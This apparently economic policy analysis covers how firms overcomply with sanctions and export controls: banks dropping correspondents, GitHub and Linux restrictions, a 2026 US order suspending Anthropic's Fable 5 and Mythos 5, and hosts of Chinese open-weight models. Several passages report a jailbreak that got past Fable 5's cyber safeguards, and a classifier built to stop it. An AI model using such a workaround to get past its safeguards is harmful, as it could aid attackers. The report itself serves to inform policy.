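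The fine on BNP Paribas probably led other banks to raise their estimates of potential penalties sharply. Borchert and colleagues note that BNP Paribas had set aside only $1.1 billion for a fine that came to almost $9 billion. Although the fine was for breaking sanctions, a correspondent reviewing its customers afterwards would worry most about banks with weak controls against any kind of crime. Lists of countries with poor money-laundering rules were an easy way to find them. In Africa the number of correspondents fell by 0.5% in 2012, 3.2% in 2014 and 5.8% in 2016, so the decline began before the fine and accelerated after it.

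### What exporters lost

Borchert and colleagues measured the harm from losing correspondent banks by studying exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey from 2011 to 2020. They asked banks when each had lost correspondents, mapped the banks' branches, and compared exporters in towns where a branch had lost one with similar exporters in towns where no branch had yet lost one. The matched sample contained 23,751 firms. Four years after the first loss, employment at the affected firms was 11.8% lower than at the others. Domestic sales rose, but not enough to replace the lost exports.

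Newer estimates compare firms by their main bank instead of their town. *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024), a column by Borchert and De Haas, reports that a firm whose bank lost a correspondent was 5.2 percentage points less likely to export soon after and 19.8 points less likely after four years. By then its export revenue was 57% lower than that of similar firms. Small and young firms were hurt most because they found it hardest to change banks, and some closed.

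The comparison is stronger than the trade studies of sanctions, because the exporters were not sanctioned and most were presumably doing lawful business. Its main weakness is that a bank may lose its correspondents because it is badly run, and a badly run bank may also serve its customers poorly in other ways. The researchers controlled for the banks' capital and lending, and they found that exports in the two groups had mostly followed similar paths before the withdrawals. Still, the 2023 version relied on reports from only 23 banks about their correspondents, so a few unusual banks could affect the result.

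A wider comparison of 17 countries in the region supports the general finding. After June 2014, export growth was on average 8 percentage points lower in countries that lost many correspondent banks than in those that lost few or none, and import growth was 24 points lower. These figures are less reliable than those for individual firms because the countries differed in many other ways.

### Fewer payments, dearer payments and cash

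Worldwide, the number and value of payments kept growing as the number of correspondents fell. In Armenia, the value more than quadrupled between 2011 and 2022 while correspondents fell by 21%. But Belize lost 54% of its correspondents, and its payments fell by 27% in number and 30% in value. Most countries found other routes, often through a third country. Rice and von Peter estimated from deposits between banks that about three quarters of all pairs of countries needed one intermediary in 2018. Eight places could not receive payments even through two intermediaries, and four Pacific islands could not send them.

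A payment that passes through more banks costs more, partly because each bank repeats the checks, as the economist Frank Smets (2025) explained in *Cross-border payments*, a speech for the Bank for International Settlements. He put the average cost of sending $200 abroad at 6.5%, or $13, in early 2025. Costs had fallen over time, but Rice and von Peter found that they generally fell less in countries that had lost more correspondents, which suggests that withdrawal slowed the decline. The local banks that Borchert and colleagues surveyed reported a much larger effect. Those that still had access to correspondent services said the cost had risen by 35% on average between 2017 and 2019.

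Some payments moved to channels that authorities supervise less closely, though nobody has a reliable total. Most countries that lost correspondent banks received more money from migrants in 2018 than in 2012. Rice and von Peter suggest that some of this money may have come as cash or cryptocurrency, but licensed transfer companies could also account for the increase.

The evidence from Somalia is clearer. Migrants' transfers made up more than a quarter of its economy, and Merchants Bank of California handled a large share of those from the United States. In 2014 American regulators ordered the bank to improve its controls, and in February 2015 it closed the accounts of Somali transfer companies. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2018 that some transfer companies without bank accounts were moving cash by courier. The closures therefore left the authorities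 with fewer records of money going to a country where they feared terrorist financing.

### Aid that the rules allowed

Aid organisations are a good test of overcompliance because sanctions often expressly exempt their work. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American association of non-profits, found that two thirds of 305 US organisations working abroad had trouble with banks. Delays were the most common problem, affecting 37%, and some organisations waited months for a transfer. Account closures were much rarer, but 42% of the organisations said they had resorted to carrying cash. The association campaigns on this issue, so it had an interest in the result, but its sample was random.

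The Government Accountability Office found less damage when it examined 18 American-funded aid projects in 2018. The organisations running 15 of them had faced banking problems in the previous five years, and seven had faced them on the project examined. Only one said the problems had harmed the project. Large organisations with government contracts can usually find another bank or wait for the money, but a small charity may not be able to.

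In Afghanistan the exemption was clear, but payments still largely stopped. After the Taliban took power in August 2021, the Treasury issued licences for humanitarian work, and in December the UN Security Council exempted aid from its own sanctions. Foreign banks remained reluctant to send money, so the United Nations flew in dollar notes. The American inspector general for Afghanistan reported in 2024 that these shipments had totalled at least $2.9 billion. The CPMI's figures show that the value of Afghanistan's SWIFT payments was 84% lower in 2022 than in 2011. Not all of this fall was due to overcompliance, because the old government had collapsed, much foreign aid had ended and Washington had frozen the central bank's reserves. But the licences were not enough to get correspondents to reopen a business in which they saw little profit and a large possible loss.

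### From correspondent banks to model hosts

A company that hosts open-weight models can be in much the same position as the bank in New York. Suppose a rule bars water companies from using Chinese models. A host sells access to Qwen to a software firm, which builds it into a product that it sells to a water company. The host sees the software firm's requests but may not know which customers they come from. If the rule made the host liable anyway, the host would have to rely on the software firm's checks on its customers, as the New York bank relies on the checks of the bank in Port Vila.

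Margins are also likely to be thin, because any host can download the same weights, so hosts compete mainly on price and speed. Legal advice and security reviews cost about the same whether a host sells a lot of Qwen or a little, so small hosts would be the most likely to drop the model. The experience of banks suggests that the remaining business would become more concentrated, and that customers who could not easily prove who they were would lose access first. An exemption for university research might fail as the exemptions for aid did, if checking that a customer was a university laboratory cost more than its account earned.

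The comparison is weaker on how much a host loses by refusing business. A correspondent bank that closes an account loses all the income from it, whereas a host that removes Qwen may keep the customer by offering an American model and lose only the difference in profit between the two. In that case, m in the decision rule is smaller, which makes a host more likely than a bank to drop a lawful product over a slight risk.

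The harm from each refusal should usually be smaller too. A bank in Port Vila cannot copy a dollar account in New York, and needs another bank's consent to replace it. If one host removes Qwen, its customers can move to another that offers the same weights, or download them and run the model themselves, as Thomson Reuters does. An exporter's loss of 57% of its foreign revenue is therefore a poor guide to what users of Chinese models would lose. The exceptions would be companies without the hardware or staff to run a large model, probably the smaller ones, as among the exporters.

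Copying also helps the users the rule is meant to stop, because it leaves fewer records. A water company's own copy of Qwen leaves fewer than the hosted service it replaced, just as cash in Somalia left fewer than the bank transfers it replaced.

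## Checking the estimate against software and AI services that were cut off

Software companies have also had to turn customers away under sanctions and export controls, and their experience applies to controls on AI models with less adjustment than banks' experience does. The closest case is the American order of June 2026, which gave an AI company one evening to decide which users it could still serve.

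### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, which was better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards to keep attackers from using this ability. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence.

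Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a jailbreak that got around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then spoke to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. On Friday 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline (Fortune, 2026).

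At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, but he gave no technical details. That night Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

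Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power to test them.

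One customer, Legion LegalTech, is a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the suit once access returned, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful. A lawyer for Legion, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, argued that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

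The order forbade Anthropic to serve Legion's Canadian developers without a licence, so their lost access belongs to F, the forbidden activity that a rule stops. Any American colleagues in San Jose could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, so their lost access belongs to A.

### Why blocking by location was not enough

The order set requirements for both location and nationality. In general, only citizens and permanent residents who were inside the United States met both, so an American in Berlin or a Canadian in Ohio without permanent residency did not qualify.

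A company can apply the test of place fairly quickly, though imperfectly, by refusing foreign internet addresses. An address usually shows a user's country but not their nationality. More than ten million people in the United States, about 3% of the population, are neither citizens nor permanent residents. If a service had a million users in the United States who resembled the population, a location block would leave about 30,000 foreigners with access. That rate is 30 in every 1,000, compared with one in 1,000 among the money transfer companies in the earlier example.

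Anthropic could have tried to keep some lawful users in other ways.

| Option | Who would have kept access | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Block foreign addresses | Everyone in the United States | Little work, but it would have left foreigners inside the country with unlicensed access |
| Verify business customers | American companies that could vouch for each user | Records of employees' status, an account for each person, and a bar on passing access to others |
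| Check identities | Individuals who proved their citizenship or permanent residence | A passport or similar document from each user, and a system to check and store it |
| Apply for licences | Customers the Commerce Department approved | An application naming the customer, and a decision from officials |

The second option would have suited some manufacturers of military equipment, because arms export rules already require them to know which employees count as foreign. Most companies have no such records, and collecting them is risky. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export control checks had discriminated against non-citizens. The settlement is a small example of R, the penalty for refusing lawful business.

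Some business customers would also have had the same problem as correspondent banks. A software company that had built Fable 5 into a product for hospitals would have had to vouch for the hospitals' staff as well as its own. Even companies that received no order had to consider their users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they needed controls based on it (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

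Checking individuals would have been slower. An ordinary driving licence doesn't prove citizenship, and a payment card shows only where the bank is. Anthropic would have had to ask a great many people for passports or immigration papers, and some lawful users would have refused. Government licences could work for a few dozen organisations but not for a public service, particularly as American rules allow up to 90 days to decide an ordinary application.

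Two weeks later, in their 26 June letter, officials approved whole organisations, including their foreign employees, so nobody had to sort an approved company's staff by nationality. This approach worked for Mythos 5 because the model had few users and Anthropic knew who they were.

### Two accounts of 12 June

White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's version on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials then imposed the control "reluctantly", Tom's Hardware reported. Sacks said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable.

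Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described something much smaller. According to the company, officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

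The two versions conflict less than they seem to, since Amodei may have refused and Anthropic may also have had no time to do anything else. The new classifier was not ready until late June, so withdrawal was the only practical way to meet the demand within 90 minutes. Anthropic had an interest in the results of its tests, but outsiders with Amazon's examples could repeat them on Kimi, whose weights are public. The administration's claim about the danger is harder to check because the letter contained no technical evidence.

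Officials may also have been worried that an adversary had access to the model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report, based on a single source, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this. If that access was the real concern, showing that other models could repeat the jailbreak would not have addressed it. Hoefer also distinguishes controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do from controlling it simply because it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's tests are evidence against the first reason but not the second. A company that doesn't know which reason officials are using can't easily predict when they will lift a control, or whether its own model will be next.

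Reactions outside the two camps also differed, and Kahn (2026) reported two of them in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Dean Ball, a former official in the same administration, called the order "cartoonish". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, replied in effect that Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its models were.

### Overcompliance, or the only safe reading?

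Americans at home could lawfully use Fable 5 throughout, so whether cutting them off was overcompliance depends on what sorting users would have cost.

The decision rule gives a rough idea, using hypothetical numbers for a subscriber in the United States who pays $20 a month. The two models were off for about 18 days, which is $12 of subscription revenue. Suppose the company keeps serving American addresses without further checks. The chance that a given subscriber is foreign is 3%, the authorities discover one such case in a hundred, and each costs $300,000, the export control statute's basic maximum for a civil penalty before adjustment for inflation. The expected penalty per subscriber is

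0.03 × 0.01 × $300,000 = $90

The company loses far less by switching the model off for 18 days. Over a full year, though, the subscriber would bring in $240, and keeping the service on might be profitable even without checks. The $90 would be lower for an honest mistake, since regulators seldom impose the maximum in those cases. But Anthropic could hardly have claimed one, because it already had the letter and knew that many of its users were foreign. The letter also included a threat of criminal penalties.

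Firms may therefore drop more lawful business under short or unpredictable controls, while they last, than under permanent ones. A company that expects a rule to last two weeks has little reason to build a system for checking passports, because it would have to recover the whole cost in that time. If it expects the rule to last for years, it can spread the cost and win back its lawful customers. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. Its subscribers also still had its older models, so it was risking less revenue than if it had closed its whole service.

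For Fable 5, cutting off everyone on 12 June was the only safe way to comply with the order. The case for cutting off every Mythos 5 user is weaker. The model had few users, all of them known organisations, and Anthropic could perhaps have asked the American ones to limit access to citizens and permanent residents within a few days. Over time, it could have done the same with large business customers of Fable 5. If the order had lasted until the autumn and Anthropic had still served nobody, that would have been overcompliance.

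Besides avoiding penalties, shutting the models down may have served a political purpose, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. When Americans lose a product too, they have a reason to complain to their own government, and four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick within a week. Anthropic restored access as soon as the controls ended, as a firm with either motive would.

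Another developer limited a release at about this time, though no order required it to. On 26 June, by agreement with the government, it gave its new models first to a "small group of trusted partners", according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government had asked for the limit, and an executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary cooperation of this kind. The limit was therefore not simply a chilling effect of the Anthropic letter, though the letter probably made the request harder to refuse.

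### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Those letters concerned particular buyers, mostly in China, but Lutnick's covered every foreigner in the world and was the first to control access to an AI model.

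What was new was mainly what the government treated as an export. When a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's servers send back an answer, but the weights stay where they are. Under the deemed export rule, the same exchange with a Canadian in Ohio counts as an export only if it is a "release" of controlled technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item, or merely having potential access to it, does not necessarily release the technology inside it. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't readily read, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it. A user of Fable 5 sees even less of the product than someone who holds a copy of an ordinary program.

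BIS's earlier advice on remote use of software also suggested otherwise, and it was still on the BIS website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Members would have had less reason to vote for it if BIS already had that power.

Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia, but his order covered Britain and Canada as well. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed that statute's procedure for interagency consultation and public notice. Their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what criteria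 the department would use to lift the control.

The government had some arguments for its position. Foreign rivals can send a model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers, which is called distillation, so access may let them copy some of its abilities. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible in part and argues that some answers could themselves count as controlled technology, for instance if they explained how to use cyberattack software that is already controlled. The case for control was clearest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights. But these arguments support controlling particular answers or the weights more easily than they support banning every foreign user.

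These doubts did not change what Anthropic did on the evening of 12 June. To act on them, it would have had to risk prosecution and then argue, perhaps for years, about the meaning of "release", which BIS's November rule on foreign data centres left open. A short-run forecast of how firms respond to an order should therefore give little weight to the chance that a court will strike it down.

### GitHub in 2019

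Sanctions on whole territories are easier for a software company to apply, because a user's location usually determines whether they apply. In July 2019, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where millions of programmers store and share code, began restricting accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea. Users there lost their paid services and their private repositories, which only people they chose could see. They could still read and contribute to most public code. GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company based the restrictions on where people lived, not their nationality, and that it understood the law not to allow a warning. Users flagged by mistake could appeal.

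Some of this went beyond what the law clearly required. The US government already allowed free services for personal communication in Iran, and it was debatable whether that covered free private repositories. GitHub took the cautious view but also asked OFAC for a licence. In January 2021 it announced that it had received one, and it restored full service in Iran, including paid accounts. GitHub said the effort had taken two years.

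GitHub's restrictions were much narrower than Anthropic's shutdown. GitHub could keep American users because its rule depended on where users were, and it kept public code open because the exception for informational materials protected at least part of the work of hosting it. Iranian programmers outside Iran were mostly unaffected, except for those restricted by mistake. But the 18 months between the restrictions and the licence were a long time for someone whose work was in a private repository.

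### Tornado Cash in 2022

A clearer case of overcompliance came three years later. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace who paid whom. OFAC sanctioned it on 8 August 2022, saying criminals had used it to launder money, including hundreds of millions of dollars stolen by North Korean hackers. GitHub removed the code the same day and suspended the accounts of several of the project's developers.

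The sanction barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, but it was unclear whether publishing its code counted as dealing. The cryptographer Matthew Green put a copy back on GitHub that month for teaching and research, and GitHub did not remove it. On 13 September OFAC stated that Americans could copy, publish and discuss the code without breaking the sanction. GitHub then restored the original repositories as read-only. This fits the rough test of overcompliance, which is whether a firm resumes an activity once it no longer fears a penalty.

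GitHub reversed most of the removal after five weeks, once OFAC had published a paragraph of guidance. The delay mattered too, because GitHub had a few hours to decide and OFAC took more than a month to issue the guidance. The guidance also did not help firms that had to process Tornado Cash transactions. By November 2022, more than two thirds of new blocks on Ethereum, the network Tornado Cash runs on, came through intermediaries that left its transactions out. Some of the people who helped build those blocks were outside the United States, and American law did not clearly require any of them to exclude the transactions.

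Tornado Cash kept running because its core parts were on Ethereum and nobody could switch them off. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that OFAC had exceeded its powers, since code that no one owns or controls is not property that sanctions can block. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025, more than two and a half years after sanctioning it. During that time, most of the lawful users the sanction had deterred had no court protection.

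### The Linux maintainers in 2024

Volunteers and companies from many countries develop Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Maintainers decide which changes go into each part of it. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its most senior developers, removed about a dozen people, nearly all with Russian links, from the official list of maintainers. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they supplied enough documentation. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the change.

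Several days later, another maintainer, James Bottomley, explained that, on lawyers' advice, the project could not keep maintainers whose employers were on OFAC's list or controlled by a listed company. This rule resembles OFAC's treatment of informational materials. Anyone may publish or read a finished program, but working with a listed company's staff on new code can look like providing a service to the company or receiving one from it. The men's earlier code therefore stayed in Linux.

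If every removed maintainer worked for a listed company, the removals may have done no more than the sanctions required. But Kroah-Hartman's note gave no reason for removing any individual, so outsiders could not tell. Checking a dozen employers would have taken a lawyer perhaps a day or two, but a free project earns nothing from a particular maintainer, so even that small cost can exceed m. The note also left it to the maintainers to prove that they were not covered, and people whose jobs were lawful may have given up their role instead of sending in documents.

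### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The other cases were mainly about how a provider treated its users. When the US government acted against Anthropic in February 2026, Anthropic's customers had to decide whether to leave, which is closer to the choice that Airbnb or Thomson Reuters would face under a rule on Chinese models.

The dispute began over a contract in which the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department held that a vendor must not restrict the military's lawful use of a critical capability. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military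 contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it.

The law behind the designation was far narrower. It lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of certain sensitive national security systems, but not tell a contractor which software to use in its payroll office. The formal letter that followed in early March stayed closer to the statute, and Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that it covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. But Hegseth did not withdraw his broader announcement, and at a hearing the government's lawyers would not agree to an order against it. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher warned contractors in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026) that the wider ban seemed to exceed the statute "but could be enforced informally". The department can decline to renew a contract,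 for example, without saying that the contractor's use of Claude was the reason.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended all three measures. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond. She also found that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government conceded that Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic had no basis in statute. A narrower case over a different rule was still pending in the appeals court in Washington when Fortune (2026) reported the ruling.

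### Did customers outside its scope leave?

The ban on all commercial activity was in force, at least on paper, for 27 days. Two large military contractors reacted differently. Lockheed Martin said it would follow direction from the President and the department and look to other suppliers. It expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single supplier. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Microsoft sells Claude through its cloud service, so it had more to lose by leaving.

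The decision rule helps explain the difference. Suppose an engineering company makes $5 million a year in profit from Pentagon contracts and uses Claude only for civilian work, where it is worth $200,000 a year more than the next best model. The company should drop Claude if it thinks keeping it creates more than a 4% chance of losing the contracts. If Claude is worth only $20,000 more than the next best model, the threshold falls to 0.4%. A contractor with good substitutes will therefore drop Claude even if it thinks the government probably won't carry out its threat.

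There is little evidence that customers outside the defence sector actually left Anthropic. The court found that more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company to express fear or confusion. This shows that the announcement worried companies well beyond those the statute covers, but not that they cancelled. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon's designation did not apply to that agency but the President's separate order did, so the partner was probably responding to what its own customer could no longer use. Trade associations of government contractors told the court that companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships, but they did not give separate counts for defence and other work.

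Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and its revenue from defence-related clients by 50 to 100%. It made these forecasts while seeking an injunction, and a court granted the injunction before anyone could test them.

Businesses in general moved in the other direction. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* uses payments by customers of the company, which provides corporate cards and handles invoices. The share of these businesses that paid Anthropic rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in a single month, just after the designation, and Ramp concluded that businesses had "shrugged" it off. More than a million consumers a day also signed up in early March, some of them apparently because they sympathized with Anthropic's position.

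Ramp's figures are good evidence that businesses did not leave Anthropic in large numbers, but they count how many businesses paid Anthropic, not how much each spent, so new small customers could hide the loss of a large contractor. Anthropic was also growing quickly before the dispute, and nobody knows how much faster it might have grown otherwise. Most of Ramp's customers probably had no Pentagon contracts to lose, so F in the decision rule was close to zero for them.

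## Forecasting how firms would respond to a rule on Chinese open-weight models

A rule on Chinese open-weight models would put more companies at risk than the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did. Their response would depend partly on how much they use these models and how much money they save by using them. Figures on both are easy to find, but the two most often quoted are missing important qualifiers.

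### The 63% and the 80%

In July 2026 the Kobeissi Letter, a market commentary account on X, reported that Chinese models accounted for a record 58% of the tokens American companies processed through OpenRouter, a routing service. It also said the share had briefly reached 63% in the first week of July. Tokens are the short pieces of text by which providers measure and charge for use. Benzinga's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US Rivals* repeated both figures without explaining how 58% could be a record if the share had already reached 63%. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) credited the 63% to GuruFocus, an investment data site, and a figure of about 60% to Bloomberg. CNBC had reported lower figures on 7 July. According to Park, a writer at the news site Forkast, CNBC found a share of at least 30% in every week since 8 February and a weekly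 peak of 46%. CNBC's data may end just before a jump in July, or CNBC may have counted American companies differently.

These figures cover only text that passed through one routing service. They leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which is how most American businesses buy AI. Ramp's payment data for July show 43.5% of businesses paying Anthropic and 39.7% paying OpenAI. Of the businesses that spent money on AI, only 6.1% paid a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January (Nolan 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*).

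A share of tokens also overstates the share of money when the models are cheap. Suppose Chinese models process 60% of a company's tokens at a tenth of the price per token. Their share of the bill is

(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 13%

The 80% figure has changed more from its original meaning. Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, told the Commerce Secretary in July that by one estimate nearly 80% of American startups build applications on Chinese models. The number seems to come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley's Lunch* (2025) attributes one version to the a16z partner Martin Casado, in which the figure described startups that pitched to the firm. a16z itself published a narrower claim, that 80% of the developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. If a quarter of startups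 built on open models and 80% of those used Chinese ones, 20% of all startups would be using Chinese models.

Payment and routing data can also miss a lot of use. Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash told the two House committees that they had paid no Chinese developer. But DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and had spent at least $5,000 on computing and serving for each, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees also found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year. That share is weak evidence of use by American companies, because it counts downloads worldwide and a single user may download the same file many times.

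The evidence suggests that a growing minority of American companies knowingly use Chinese models, and that an unknown number of others use them inside products such as Cursor.

A rule would also need to account for how these companies access the models. Some download the weights and run them. Many others pay American hosts or routers to keep their data in the United States, as WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reported. Ramp's June list of its fastest-growing software vendors included DeepSeek, which indicates that some pay the Chinese developer directly. No public data show how much use goes through each channel.

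### What the models save

Chinese models cost about a fifth as much as Anthropic's Claude in a test that gave each model the same work. CNBC ran a standard set of test questions once through several models, and PixelMind AI gives the bills as $4,811 for Claude, $1,071 for DeepSeek and $948 for Kimi. The gap in list prices can be much larger. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5.00 per million input tokens, about 36 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14. That comparison is less fair because Flash is a cheap model and GPT-5.5 an expensive one, and a cheaper model may need more tokens for the same job.

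Lindy, a San Francisco startup that makes AI assistants, saved more. By the middle of 2026 it was spending more on Anthropic's models than on the salaries of more than two dozen employees. It then moved its work to DeepSeek V4, and its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said the cost fell to a tenth. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, took this account from an interview Crivello gave to American public radio.

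Neither comparison gives the loss a company would suffer under a rule, because the company would choose its next best option. Suppose a startup spends $100,000 a year on a hosted copy of Qwen and would pay five times as much for a leading American closed model. If it moved everything, its bill would rise by $400,000. If an American open-weight model could do three quarters of the work at Qwen's price, the bill would be

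$75,000 + (5 × $25,000) = $200,000

and the loss would be only $100,000. The House committees noted that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones, so the first figure is probably closer for demanding work and the second for routine work.

Firms might stop using Chinese models for some tasks without replacing them. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, found that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. This suggests that some companies use cheap models for tasks they would not pay an American lab to do.

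### A host decides whether to stay

The decision rule from the banking examples can be applied to a company that hosts Chinese models. The figures here are illustrative. The host earns a margin of $2 million a year from these models, and complying with a new liability rule would cost it $0.5 million. The chance that a breach occurs and the authorities or a customer hold the host responsible (p × q) is 1% a year, and the liability would be $300 million. Staying costs

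$0.5 million + (1% × $300 million) = $3.5 million

so the host drops the models. If the government caps the liability at $50 million, the cost falls to $0.5 million + $0.5 million = $1 million, and the host stays. The tipping point is a liability of $150 million.

A smaller host with a margin of $100,000 leaves in both cases, because compliance alone costs five times that margin. A cap therefore protects only large hosts.

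Both results can change. The large host might keep most of its customers by offering them an American model, and earn $1.2 million from that. Dropping the Chinese models would then cost it only $0.8 million, so it would drop them even with the $50 million cap. The cap would have to fall below $30 million for the host to keep offering them.

The small host might stay if it ignored the rule's paperwork. A company worth $2 million can't lose $300 million, so a 1% annual chance of losing everything has an expected cost of only $20,000 a year. Even if skipping the checks raised that chance to 4%, the expected cost of $80,000 would still be less than its margin. A high liability could therefore drive out careful small hosts while careless ones stay.

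Routing services work on especially thin margins. OpenRouter takes a fee of about 5%, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, so a customer who spends $1 million a year on Chinese models brings in $50,000 before costs. A 1% yearly chance of a $5 million loss would be an expected loss of the same amount. But Chinese models provide more than half of OpenRouter's volume, and the company's annualised revenue reached an estimated $140 million in July, according to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. OpenRouter therefore has more reason to try to keep this business than a cloud company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

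### What companies have done under threat

Officials pressured users of Chinese models throughout 2026. In April the two House committees wrote to the chief executives of Airbnb and Anysphere, asking about their use of Chinese models, why they chose them and any contact with the developers (Jones 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). In July administration officials revived talk of a ban. On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other agencies issued an advisory accusing six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and related services from their systems.

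No company appears to have announced that it dropped Chinese models because of this pressure alone. Several publicly adopted them or carried on.

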